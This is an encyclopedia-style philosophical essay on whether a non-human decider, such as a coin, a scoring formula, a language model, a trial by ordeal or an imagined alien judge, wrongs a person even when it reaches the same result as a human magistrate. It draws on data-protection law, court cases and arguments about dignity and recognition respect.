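# The ethics of non-human decisions about people's rights and liberties

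## What it means for a non-human to decide about a person

The ethics of non-human decisions concerns cases in which something other than a human being decides whether a person goes to prison, stays in a country, keeps a job or receives public support. Computers are the usual example, but people have also settled disputes by drawing lots. Much criticism of automated decisions is about mistakes and prejudice. Moral and legal philosophers also ask whether anything is wrong with a non-human decision when it is as accurate as a human one would have been. Those who think so appeal to dignity, responsibility, impartiality, a right to reasons or a hearing, or equality between citizens. Others hold that a person who receives the correct result has no grounds for complaint.

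### Terms

A *decider* is whatever settles the outcome of a case, as opposed to whatever advises on it, records it or announces it. A decider need not have a mind. European lawyers had to consider early on whether a program can decide, because a 1995 directive on data protection gave people a right against certain automated "decisions" without defining the word. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) noted that a decision ordinarily suggests a mental act, such as forming an opinion of someone, which would exclude anything a program does. But he argued that software's logical steps are close enough to human reasoning to count under the directive, and that one could also call the programmer the decider. The programmer is a poor candidate, because someone who wrote a benefits program in 2019 has never heard of the claimant whose support it stops in 2026. It is clearer to call the program the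 decider and to ask separately who should answer for what it does.

A *decision about a person* is a decision on one identified person's case that fixes what that person may do, keep or receive, whether or not they agree. A speeding fine is one, but a speed limit is not, because it applies to everybody. Nor is a doctor's recommendation if the patient can decline it. A refusal counts even when it leaves the person's situation unchanged. Bygrave's example is a group of job applicants who take a psychometric test, after which none of them gets an offer.

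A *right*, as used here, is a claim on someone else. If a statute entitles a disabled man to support, he has a claim to payment from the agency, and a wrongful refusal denies him that right. A *liberty* is the freedom to do something that one has no duty to refrain from, such as walking home or taking a job. Detention removes liberties. Some decisions about a person neither deny a right nor remove a liberty. For example, an unsuccessful job applicant usually had no right to the post, though she may have had a right to fair consideration. A *moral agent* is a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them, and be held responsible for what it does.

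### Adviser, drafter and decider

A machine can play four roles in a decision about a person. An adviser gives information or a recommendation to a human who decides. A drafter writes the order, or the reasons for it, and a human changes or signs the text. A decider subject to review settles the case unless someone takes it to a human who has the power to change the result. A final decider settles the case with no such recourse. These roles describe what happens in practice, which may differ from what an agency's rules or publicity suggest.

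A magistrate (the judge who handles first hearings after an arrest) may have a risk score and a few minutes for each file. The score is officially advice, but if she would have signed whatever order it pointed to, then the score settled the outcome and she only announced it. Bygrave similarly read the directive to mean that a decision is "solely" automated when nobody exercises any real influence on it, even if it is issued under a person's name. People tend to defer to such tools, and *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, lists this "automation bias" among the main risks of using them in court. Frequent agreement with the score is weak evidence that the magistrate defers to it, since two good judges of the same file would also agree often. Her response when the score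 is plainly wrong is better evidence.

When a system drafts the decision, the blurring happens earlier. Suppose a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) writes a detention order with two pages of reasons, and the magistrate reads them, finds no mistake and signs. She has checked an argument for detention but may never have worked out the argument for release, and the model has already selected which facts in the file she reads about. Satterthwaite reports a related worry from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, that judges may stop explaining their decisions and start justifying why they departed from the system's result.

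A benefits program is a decider subject to review if it stops a man's payments and sends him a letter offering review by an officer. If he asks for review, the program's decision is in effect a proposal to the officer, but if he misses the deadline because he cannot read the letter, the decision is final. The same program can therefore play different roles for different claimants.

A program can also make final decisions while appearing only to give advice. If an employer's program ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top twenty applications, the ranking is advice about those twenty. It also rejects the other 380, although nobody in the company would describe it as a decision to do so.

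### The detention case and the equal-outcome comparison

One case makes it easier to compare the arguments. Police have arrested a woman for burglary, and a court must either detain her until her trial or release her. The file contains the charge, her previous convictions, a court date that she missed three years ago, her address and her job. Four deciders receive this file, in four versions of the story, and each produces an order for detention:

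- a magistrate, who reads the file and weighs what is in it;
- a coin, with heads for detention and tails for release;
- a scoring formula, which adds points for convictions and missed court dates, subtracts points for a fixed address and a job, and orders detention above a set total;
- a language model, which processes the file and writes an order with a paragraph of reasons.

The woman spends the same weeks in the same cell in every version. Yet many people would say that a decision by coin gives her a complaint that a decision by the magistrate does not. They disagree about whether a decision by the formula or the model gives her the same complaint.

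The *equal-outcome comparison* assumes that a human and a non-human decider reach the same result equally reliably, so that any remaining objection is to the decider itself. Without that assumption, the discussion drifts towards faults that a better machine would not have. If a formula detains too many people, the remedy is a more accurate formula. If it scores one ethnic group more harshly than another at the same level of risk, someone can correct or withdraw it, and if it costs too much, the price may fall. These complaints are serious, and in practice they may be the most serious ones, but they apply equally to a careless, prejudiced or expensive magistrate, so they do not explain why it should matter that the decider is not human.

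Equal accuracy is not enough for the comparison. Suppose the magistrate and the formula each give the right order in 90 cases out of 100. They might err on the same ten files, or each might err on a different ten, so that they disagree about twenty people. A woman whom the formula wrongly detains could then say that the magistrate would have released her, which is a complaint about the result. So the comparison has to hold fixed both the result in her own case and the reliability across cases. The coin matches the result in her case by luck and normally fails to match the reliability, since it would agree with the magistrate only about half the time. It belongs in the comparison only for files that support detention and release equally well, or if one stipulates a run of luck.

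The outcome may not be fully separable from who decides it. The law often leaves a magistrate some discretion, and perhaps "the right order" in a hard case just means the order that a competent magistrate makes after proper thought. A formula could then copy right orders but could not arrive at them independently. *Can Should Computers Replace Judges*, a law-review article, examines a similar problem: whether law can ever dictate a result against a judge's personal inclinations. Its test is whether a programmer could make a computer do the judge's work. The decider looks replaceable if law does dictate results, but if inclination fills the gaps, it matters a good deal whose inclination it is. This doubt is fair, but the comparison is still useful because "detain" and "release" describe what happens to the woman, whoever gives the order. An objection that survives the comparison may still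 be weak, since the comparison clarifies what the objection is about but not how strong it is.

### From Weizenbaum to European law

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made almost this objection fifty years ago. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's sentences into questions, and it alarmed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) distinguished deciding, which he considered calculation and therefore programmable, from choosing, which depends on judgment. (A "decider" in the sense above may do either.) In a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and can flip coins in very sophisticated ways, but ought not to be given such tasks. They might even reach "correct" decisions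 in some cases, he wrote, but always on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, argued that people should not accept a computer's grounds for judging certain human affairs, even when its result is right. Human beings learn to judge these affairs by growing up and living among other people. A computer acquires its knowledge in some other way, so he concluded that its intelligence about them, and therefore its grounds, will always be alien. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had read Weizenbaum's book as saying that machines could never reason as powerfully as people, but Weizenbaum answered that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. His argument depends most on the claim that people should not accept alien grounds in these affairs, which is also the claim he supports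 least. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist that cured people, and anyone who would replace a magistrate with a formula could make the same reply.

Weizenbaum believed that patients in therapy with a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, a prediction that evidence could support or refute. His concern also applies to human deciders. He made the comparison himself with surgeons who, after years of cutting and sewing, see their patients only as objects, and a magistrate with a long list of files can surely treat an arrested woman the same way. If the wrong lies in treating someone as less than a whole person, we need a further argument that a machine decider always does this and that a human one need not.

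France legislated soon afterwards. The French Senate's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the definitive text of the law of January 1978. Under its second article, no court decision that involves an assessment of human conduct may rest on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions may use such processing, but not as their *only* basis. The third article lets people know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results others use against them. In courts, the ban covers advice as well as decisions, so a magistrate who relied on a personality profile as one ground among several would break it. The ban has no exception for accurate profiles, which suggests that it was meant to prevent more than error. But it applies only to profiling, not to all decisions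 by machines. Read literally, the article would cover a formula that scored the arrested woman's character but not the coin. The ban on using profiles as a basis for court decisions has lasted, and Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, restated it when the French parliament revised its data protection rules.

The weaker French rule, which barred automated profiling as the sole basis for a decision, is the one that spread. According to Bygrave, fewer than a handful of countries had a similar rule until Article 15 of the 1995 directive required every member state of the European Union to grant a right against decisions that rest solely on automated evaluation of a person and have legal or other significant effects. He notes that states could satisfy this by giving people an opportunity to object, so automated decisions could go ahead whenever nobody objected. The European Commission had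 given two main reasons for the rule. The first was that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and they lose that chance if an institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. The second was that a computer's output looks so objective that officials may give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibilities. The first reason would hold even if the machine were always right. The second is only partly about error, because officials can abdicate their responsibilities even to a machine that makes no mistakes. The rule passed, with changes, into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio read the regulation's provisions on automated decisions as carrying constitutional values into data protection law.

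### Machine deciders in 2025 and 2026

In the courts, much of what the press calls a robot judge is a drafting aid. The local court in Frankfurt tested Frauke, a program that picks out the details of airline passengers' compensation claims and suggests text for the judgment, but the judge chooses the result. In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the island's courts, announced a system that drafts judgments in drunk-driving and fraud cases for a judge to revise. Estonia, the best-known case, was wrongly reported to be building a robot judge. *Wired* reported that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design one for small claims, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the claim. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article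 misleading and says that no such project, or even ambition, had existed in the Estonian public sector. The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a simple procedure for collecting debts, and did not rule out using artificial intelligence to help judges. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Lauri, an adviser on the Estonian courts, lists first drafts of judgments as a next step.

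Payment orders come closer to a real machine decision. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), a program prepares the orders from what the parties supply, for claims of up to €8,000, while staff check matters such as jurisdiction and the delivery of documents. Creditors can enforce the orders like judgments, but a debtor can object, so the program is at most a decider subject to review. Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* counts 31,120 such matters in that year. The courts have since stopped using the procedure for payday loans because, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*, it does not allow for examining whether a claim is sound. Better software might meet that complaint, and Lauri lists automated checks for responsible lending. In welfare,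 governments use programs to predict fraud, long-term unemployment and danger to children, and many of these predictions go to an official as advice. Australia's benefits agency went further in the Robodebt scheme of the late 2010s, automating the detection and collection of supposed debts and pursuing many people who owed nothing. Employers may not know which role their own software plays. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 of them and concluded in March 2026 that most organisations did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions without the legally required safeguards.

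## Coins, corporations and alien judges as test cases

The coin, the formula and the language model in the detention case differ from the magistrate in several ways. They are not human, but they may also fail to understand what detention means to the woman, nobody can discipline them, and they do not belong to her society. Someone who objects to them as "not human" could really be objecting to any of these differences. One way to find out which is to examine deciders that share some of the magistrate's properties and lack others. Companies and public agencies decide about people every day, medieval courts based verdicts on ordeals by hot iron, and philosophers have imagined judges from other planets. People who decide by tossing a coin are also a useful test case.

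### When it is fair to draw lots

People accept lotteries for some important decisions. Schools with too few places draw lots among applicants, and in 1969 the United States drew birth dates to decide which young men to draft first. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome explained why a lottery can be fair as well as convenient. On his account, a claim is a reason to give someone a good that we owe them, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, a hospital cannot split it, and giving it to neither would treat them equally but waste the kidney. A lottery gives each patient an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the kidney.

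This justification applies only when a good is scarce and indivisible and the claims to it are at least roughly equal. Criminal sentences rarely meet those conditions, but Alan Friess, a criminal court judge in New York, used a coin to decide one. *Toss decides justice* (The Press, 1982) reports that Jeffrey Jones, an 18-year-old pickpocket, had pleaded guilty, and Friess said he would jail him for 30 days. Jones suggested 20. Friess asked whether Jones was a gambling man, had the prosecutor produce a coin and handed it to Jones, who called tails and won the shorter sentence. The district attorney called the incident outrageous.

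Friess could have given Jones 20 days without taking anything from another defendant, so there were no competing claims for a lottery to settle. Jones presumably had a claim to the sentence his offence deserved, and an even chance of getting it is a poor substitute when the judge could work out what it was. But perhaps a reasonable judge might have chosen either 20 or 30 days, in which case neither result would have been a mistake. Jones also cannot complain that the coin left him worse off, because Friess had already announced 30 days and the toss could only help him. Others may have a better complaint, such as a pickpocket whose judge gave 30 days for the same offence without tossing a coin.

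James Michael Shull, a Virginia judge, lost his job in 2007 after tossing a coin to settle two parents' dispute over who would have the better part of a divided Christmas visit. According to the charges set out by the Virginia Supreme Court, he tossed a coin twice while court was in session. ABA Journal's *VA Judge Removed for Thigh Inspection, Coin Flip* reports that he was also removed for ordering a woman who wanted protection from her husband to lower her pants so that he could see a wound, so we cannot infer how seriously the court would have taken the coin toss alone. But the court did object to the toss itself. In a passage quoted in Bdaily's *Judge sacked after coin toss verdict* (2007), it said that a coin toss suggests that courts subject people to "games of chance in serious matters without regard to the evidence or applicable law".

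Courthouse News' *Judge Removed For Demeaning Litigants* reports Shull's defence that he wanted to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves and to show them that his own award "would be as random as a coin toss". The defence has some merit. In *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), the social theorist Jon Elster argued that if both parents are fit to bring up a child, a court often cannot tell which of them would do it better, and a long inquiry into the question can itself hurt the child. A coin toss spares the family that inquiry. Shull's case fits this argument badly, though, because the parents could have taken turns from year to year.

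A school that admits pupils by lottery has usually decided, for reasons it can state, that the applicants' claims are equal and that comparing them further would be pointless or unfair. An unsuccessful applicant cannot learn why she lost rather than the child next door, but she can learn why the school held a lottery, and she can argue that it should have considered her disability first. A judge would be in a similar position if he heard the evidence, found it evenly balanced, said so and then tossed a coin. The court's complaint about "evidence or applicable law" would then have much less force. So part of what is wrong with the coin-tossing judge is that he doesn't first decide whether the claims are equal, which a human being has to do in a fair lottery too.

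The same fault can occur on a jury, where every decider is human. Deseret News' *Is justice served when man is convicted via a coin flip* (2000) describes the 1995 trial of Isidro Samuel Reyes on a drugs charge. One juror, Shakeed Fareed, believed Reyes was not guilty and was the last to hold out. After two days of indecision he went to his car and tossed a quarter, with heads for guilty. It came up heads, so he decided on the best of three, and it came up heads again. He voted guilty, and the judge gave Reyes seven years in prison. The coin overrode what Fareed believed rather than breaking a tie in his mind. Reyes can make much the same complaint against Fareed as he could against a machine that picked verdicts at random, so having a human decider does not protect anyone from this wrong.

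The legal theorist Neil Duxbury thought that lawyers undervalue lotteries. In *Random Justice* (1999) he argued that drawing lots may be the cheapest and most impartial method when the law is indeterminate and a court's reasons would be open to serious dispute. He took the widespread resistance to this idea as a sign that people care more about legal processes than about results. If he is right, many people already accept that a decision can be objectionable even when its result is not. But this doesn't mean they should object to an accurate machine in the way they object to a coin. A formula can leave out something important, but it does respond to evidence. The arrested woman's missed court date, for example, adds points to her score, though it would have no effect on how a coin lands.

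### The ordeal

Until the thirteenth century, courts in much of Europe settled some criminal charges by ordeal. In the ordeal of hot iron, the accused carried a heated weight for about nine feet, a priest bandaged the hand, and three days later the court inspected it. The court found the accused innocent if the wound was clean and guilty if it was festering. In the ordeal of cold water, the court lowered the accused into a pool and treated sinking as a sign of innocence. How a burn heals is no better evidence of theft than a coin toss, so it looks as though these societies let a piece of hot metal decide who would hang.

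People who used trial by ordeal called it the judgment of God, and a priest had to bless the iron or the water before it would count. They believed that God decided the case and the wound only showed his decision. They were accepting a non-human decider, but one they believed was perfectly just and knew exactly what the accused had done. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of the Church's leaders, forbade priests to take part. Four years later the English crown told its judges to manage without ordeals, and juries gradually took over. Kings and clergy had other motives for the change, but it suggests that the iron had little authority without the belief that God acted through it.

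The economist Peter Leeson has proposed that priests often decided the outcome of ordeals themselves. *Ordeals* (2012) argues that a guilty person who believed in divine judgment would rather confess or settle than carry the hot iron. Those who agreed to carry it were therefore mostly innocent, and a priest who understood this could let the iron cool. A surviving register from Várad, in medieval Hungary, shows that nearly two thirds of those who went through with the ordeal were found innocent, which is indirect evidence of what the priests were doing. If Leeson is right, people accepted human decisions because they thought God had made them. Acceptance of a decider can therefore rest on a false belief about it, and someone who willingly submits to a scoring formula because computers are "objective" may be making a similar mistake.

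### Corporations and public agencies

When a council refuses a family housing or a company dismisses a driver, the decision is issued in the organisation's name. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restates this view and extends it to machines. He defines an *intentional agent* as something that has representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. His examples of groups that meet this definition include firms, universities, states and courts with several judges.

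List argues that we have provisional grounds for thinking that some organisations are literally agents. The first premise is that social scientists cannot explain what certain organisations do without treating them as agents, as economists do when they model a firm as maximising its profits. The second is that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it has that property. The argument does not apply to pedestrians who happen to share a street, because treating them as one agent would not help explain what they do.

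In many cases, an organisation's decisions are really the decisions of the people in it. If a caseworker reads the file and refuses the housing, she is the decider, even though the letter carries the council's name. But a group can also reach a decision that none of its members would have made. Suppose three judges hear the burglary case, and the law allows detention only if the evidence is strong, the woman is likely to miss her trial, and no milder measure would do. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so each would release her. Yet each condition has two votes out of three, so if the panel votes on the conditions separately and applies the law to the results, it detains her. List cites formal results showing that this kind of gap between a group and its members is hard to avoid if the group is to have consistent views of its own.

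Some philosophers doubt that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's view with an account, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, of how individuals align their intentions. The panel example does not depend on the answer. Even if there are only three judges and a voting rule, no human being in the room has decided that the woman should be detained. She might well complain about the voting rule, since every judge would have let her go, but it would be strange for her to complain that she had not been judged by human beings.

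It would be strange because the judges still read the file, understand what a cell is like and form a view on each condition, and she can put arguments to them. Pettit calls an organisation "conversable" if outsiders can challenge what it does by giving it moral reasons and can expect reasons in return. List cites compliance departments and ethics committees as ways companies achieve this. One of his reviewers wondered whether a company is conversable only because its staff are. List replied that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, and that a machine might do so by some other mechanism, although he does not claim that any existing machine does. He also accepts that the two cases differ, because groups consist of people, whereas people only design and operate machines.

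We can test how much this difference matters by removing the people gradually. Imagine a benefits agency where forty officers decide cases together under a fixed set of rules. The agency replaces them with programs, one at a time, and its results don't change. At the end it has the same name, rules and budget, and a claimant can still sue it. (Shawn Bayern, a legal scholar, has argued that American law already allows a company with no members, run entirely by a program, though other lawyers doubt it.) Many people would feel that the claimant has lost something by the time the last officer leaves. If List is right about groups, however, the agency was deciding her case from the start, not a human being. But it no longer has anyone inside it who could understand her situation and be moved by it.

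List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody else takes on full liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, argues that requiring moral machines is too onerous, partly because there are other ways to check their quality. This is a reasonable point about preventing bad decisions, but it does not address the case of the claimant at the automated agency, who received as good a decision as they would have before automation.

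### The alien judge

Nobody has encountered a non-human with all the other qualities of a good magistrate, so philosophers have to invent one. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to imagine a Martian who knows the position of every particle in a universe where physical laws fix everything that happens. The Martian can work out, word for word, what a human judge would have written in any case, and people give him the judge's job. If he orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe how particles were arranged and what a court's printer would therefore have produced.

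Ebrahimi Afrouzi uses the Martian to argue that a legal decision must be made for the right kind of reason. His Martian lacks such reasons by stipulation, so he is both non-human and unable to judge on moral grounds. To separate these two traits, suppose a different alien takes over the burglary case. She reads the file, understands that the woman could lose her job if she spends a few weeks in a cell, and weighs this against the risk that the woman will not return for trial. She listens to the woman's lawyer and explains her order truthfully. A judicial commission can remove the alien for misconduct. She reaches the same results as a good human magistrate, as reliably and for the same sort of reasons.

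Someone who still objects has to explain why being human matters. One answer is that nobody can fully understand a human life without having lived one. That may be true, in which case the example is impossible. But then the alien's lack of understanding would disqualify her, rather than the fact that she isn't human. A wealthy magistrate who has never worried about losing a job has a smaller gap in her understanding, and we usually expect her to close it by listening and using her imagination. Similarly, if people learn to judge human affairs by growing up among other people, as Weizenbaum held, an alien who had grown up in the woman's town would qualify, and a human raised alone by machines might not.

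Another answer is that the alien is an outsider. Suppose she arrived last week, has no obligation to obey the laws she applies and can leave whenever she likes. Now suppose instead that she has lived in the town for forty years, votes, pays taxes and would be tried in the same court if she were accused of burglary. Anyone who objects only to the newcomer is objecting to her lack of membership in the community, since both are equally alien. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions an argument by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen that a judge must belong to the community, and replies that colonial judges were able to judge without belonging. But many of the people they ruled thought they had no right to, which is a different objection and perhaps a good one. However, Hong Kong's highest court and the courts of several Pacific island states have included foreign judges under local law, so a judge may need the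 community's authorisation rather than membership in it.

Our reactions to such examples are not very reliable, because people have seen many films about alien invasions and find it hard to keep believing that the visitor is as wise and well-meaning as she is supposed to be. Still, it is difficult to find an objection to the resident alien that neither sounds like prejudice nor assumes she lacks one of the properties she is supposed to have, so being non-human does not seem objectionable in itself.

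### What each decider lacks

The table below compares the deciders on four properties. A decider is *answerable* if others can demand an account from it and impose consequences on it. The entries for the agency assume that it still has human staff, and those for the ordeal describe what believers thought. Several entries for machines are open to dispute. A formula can display the points it added up, but a total of points may not be a reason to lock someone up. A language model can write out reasons, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi denies that such reasons are the actual basis of a machine's decision. Someone who rejects both the coin and the newly arrived alien as "non-human" is making two different complaints, because the coin lacks all four properties and the alien lacks only one.

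| Decider | Moral understanding | Answerability | Ability to give reasons | Membership in the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human magistrate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coin | No | No | No | No |
| God, acting through the ordeal | Yes | No | Gives a verdict only | No |
| Public agency | Through its staff | Yes | Through its staff | Through its staff |
| Newly arrived alien | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
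| Resident alien | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring formula | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Language model | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |

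## Dignity and being decided about by a machine

People who object to machine deciders often say that using them violates human dignity. This objection can apply even when a machine and a human would reach the same outcome, because a correct decision can still insult someone. For example, an employer may choose the right person for redundancy but insult her by telling her by text message. But "dignity" has several meanings, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

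### Senses of dignity

Dignity, in its most familiar modern sense, is the *inherent worth* that every person has equally. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) makes it a foundation of human rights, and the German constitution (1949) declares it inviolable. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) discusses a puzzle about this sense. We say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, yet we also believe that nobody could take it from them. One solution is that the guards failed to respect a worth the prisoners kept, while the prisoners lost something else, such as social standing. Likewise, no decider can reduce the inherent worth of the arrested woman in the detention case. At most, someone can fail to respect it, so we need an account of what respecting it involves.

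Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. Someone who borrows money with no intention of repaying it uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not agree to this if he knew about it. A court that detains the woman only to frighten other burglars may be using her in the same way, whether a magistrate or a formula makes the decision. Kant's ban is therefore more relevant to the purposes of detention than to who should order it.

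German constitutional law turns a related idea into a test for public authorities. Orwat (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* that the Federal Constitutional Court's *object formula* forbids the state to make a human being a mere object of its action. In a 1969 case about an official survey, the court said that the state may not compulsorily catalogue people's entire personalities as if they were things. The formula needs to be more precise, because every prisoner is to some extent an object of state action. The court's *subject formula* forbids treatment that fundamentally calls into question someone's status as a subject, meaning a person who has value for their own sake. The constitutional lawyer Wolfram Höfling suggests asking whether other safeguards protect that status when one party has power over another. On his approach, detention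 by a scoring formula might be compatible with the woman's dignity if she could promptly put her case to someone with the power to release her.

Dignity once meant *rank*, which a bishop or a nobleman had and a farm labourer did not. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern dignity keeps the idea of rank but gives everybody a high one. This suggests an argument against machine deciders. English nobles accused of serious crimes were tried by other nobles, so if everyone is now noble, perhaps everyone should be judged by someone of equal rank, which a machine does not have. According to Sharkey, Ariadna Pop considered a similar argument about autonomous weapons, that it is an indignity to be killed by a lesser entity, but noted that opponents of these weapons do not use it. They may be wise not to, since few drivers object to being caught by a speed camera because it ranks below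 them. Rank also survives as the *dignity of office*, the standing that a judge has because of her role and loses when she leaves it.

*Recognition respect* is a way of treating people rather than a property they have. The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the term in 1977 for giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. He contrasted it with *appraisal respect*, which is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements. A magistrate may have a low opinion of the arrested woman and still give her recognition respect by taking seriously how being held in a cell would affect her life. Because this kind of respect concerns how someone deliberates, it seems the most likely to explain why it should matter who or what decides, even if the result is the same.

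### Susienka's argument

Christine Susienka, an American philosopher, has based an objection to machine deciders on recognition respect. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), concentrates on decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A high-stakes decision within such a relationship calls for recognition respect.
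2. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. So handing the decision to an AI system denies the person recognition respect and degrades them, even if the system reaches the same result as a human expert.

Someone bears the moral weight of a decision when they endorse it for this particular person, understand what it will mean for that person's life, and take responsibility for it. Susienka distinguishes the absence of such a person from a responsibility gap, which usually concerns who should answer for a mistake. Suppose an insurer's program correctly refuses to pay for a dying man's treatment. There is no mistake to answer for, but in her view he still deserved a decision from someone who appreciated what was at stake for him.

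One might object that a court that uses the same computer program to judge every defendant treats them all as equals. Susienka answers that equal treatment is not enough, because the defendant is vulnerable to the judge and should be seen by her as a human being of equal worth. This is a fair reply, since a court could treat everyone equally badly. But some high-stakes decisions seem respectful even though nobody considers the individual. In the American draft lottery, no official asked whether a particular man should go to war. People had many complaints about the draft, but a lottery that gives everyone's life the same weight does not obviously insult anybody. Susienka could reply that the officials who drew the dates had no special relationship with each man. That reply does not apply to mandatory sentences, because an English judge must give an adult murderer a life sentence even if she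 has listened to him for weeks and thinks the sentence too harsh.

Susienka would probably agree that something is missing when judges impose sentences they do not endorse. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who wrote that in a free society any statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. She gives the example of juries that acquit people who are guilty under the law. Some human decisions therefore also involve the wrong she describes, though this is no reason to reject her argument.

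The claim that someone must bear the moral weight of a decision is harder to assess, because it could be about feelings or about commitment. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about someone else "ought not leave us cold". But a magistrate on her fortieth bail hearing of the day may feel nothing and still read the file carefully. If feelings are necessary, the defendant has a complaint against this magistrate but not against an anguished colleague who would have given the same order in the same words. Requiring feelings seems too demanding, since the defendant might never find out which kind of magistrate decided the case.

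If commitment is what matters, a magistrate could supply it for a result that a formula produced. She could read the file, agree with the formula, sign the order and answer for it. Susienka doubts that this would happen often. Officials feel pressure to accept what a system recommends, and she quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. A case described by Nolan, in *No Dehumanising Tech*, supports this doubt. In 2017 the American immigration authorities changed a risk assessment tool so that it always recommended detention. Officers could override it, but few did, and the number of detentions rose sharply. However, this was one agency, and another might give its officers more time and protect those who disagreed with the tool. If commitment is what matters, Susienka's argument rules out machine deciders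 and officials who sign whatever a machine recommends, but it allows a machine to advise a magistrate who makes the decision herself.

Perhaps someone could also take responsibility for many decisions at once. A minister who introduces the formula may know that it will detain about two thousand people a year, think hard about what this means for them, and accept responsibility for it. Susienka would say this is not enough, because the minister endorses a policy and has never heard of the woman. But parliaments do the same when they fix a mandatory sentence. Anyone who accepts mandatory sentences but rejects the formula needs to explain why responsibility at a distance is enough for the sentences and not for the formula.

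Susienka argues that AI systems cannot bear moral weight because they have no self-consciousness or emotions and do not share human vulnerability. Even if a machine could bear that weight, she doubts that we should give it to something that lacks the obligations people have to one another. The resident alien from the previous section presumably has such obligations, so Susienka's argument gives no reason to reject the alien as a judge.

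Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further step, because a lack of respect is not always degrading. A storm that destroys someone's house shows him no respect, but it does not degrade him. Fritts and Cabrera make a similar distinction in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*. In a survey of 484 human resources workers, the most common ethical worry about hiring software was that it would "dehumanise" recruitment. They point out that the word can mean treating people as less than human, which is always seriously wrong, or merely leaving people out of a process, which is often harmless. For example, people don't object when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans a floor instead of a person.

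Susienka can answer that the court, unlike the storm, owes the woman recognition because of its relationship with her. This makes Susienka's argument more convincing for judges and doctors than for a shop that refuses a stranger credit. But the court could show recognition outside the decision itself. It could give the woman a lawyer, let her speak, bring her to trial quickly and treat her decently in custody, while leaving the choice between detention and release to an accurate formula. A defender of Susienka has to explain why this would not be enough recognition. The best answer may be that the court has the most power over the woman when it decides whether to lock her up.

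### Effects on the people who hand decisions over

Susienka also argues that handing over high-stakes decisions to machines degrades the people who do it. She believes that a life worthy of human dignity involves using one's moral capacities. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she holds that citizens of a democracy need a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her must keep asking whether the law is a good one. If programs apply the law instead, judges and citizens may stop asking. Susienka thinks that even a single case does some harm of this kind, and that the harm becomes serious as the practice spreads.

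This is partly a prediction and could be wrong. A magistrate who no longer handles routine bail cases might think harder about the difficult ones. Citizens also already leave most public decisions to officials, and few feel degraded by it. Susienka could reply that officials are at least people who take on the responsibility on everyone's behalf. But even if she is right, it would be odd for the detained woman to complain about what the formula has done to the magistrate's character. The effect on deciders gives society a reason to be careful with machine decisions, but it is not an additional wrong to the woman.

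Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), are also concerned with deciders, but they start from the dignity of office. They argue that AI can diminish people's social dignity, the standing they have through their roles, but not their inherent dignity, which nothing can diminish. They imagine a stranger spitting near the feet of an appeal judge, Cynthia, as she walks to lunch. He offends against her social dignity but not her dignity as a judge, because he doesn't know that she is one and she is not acting as one. Judicial dignity depends on robes, courtrooms and public recognition, and on judges doing what the public expects of them.

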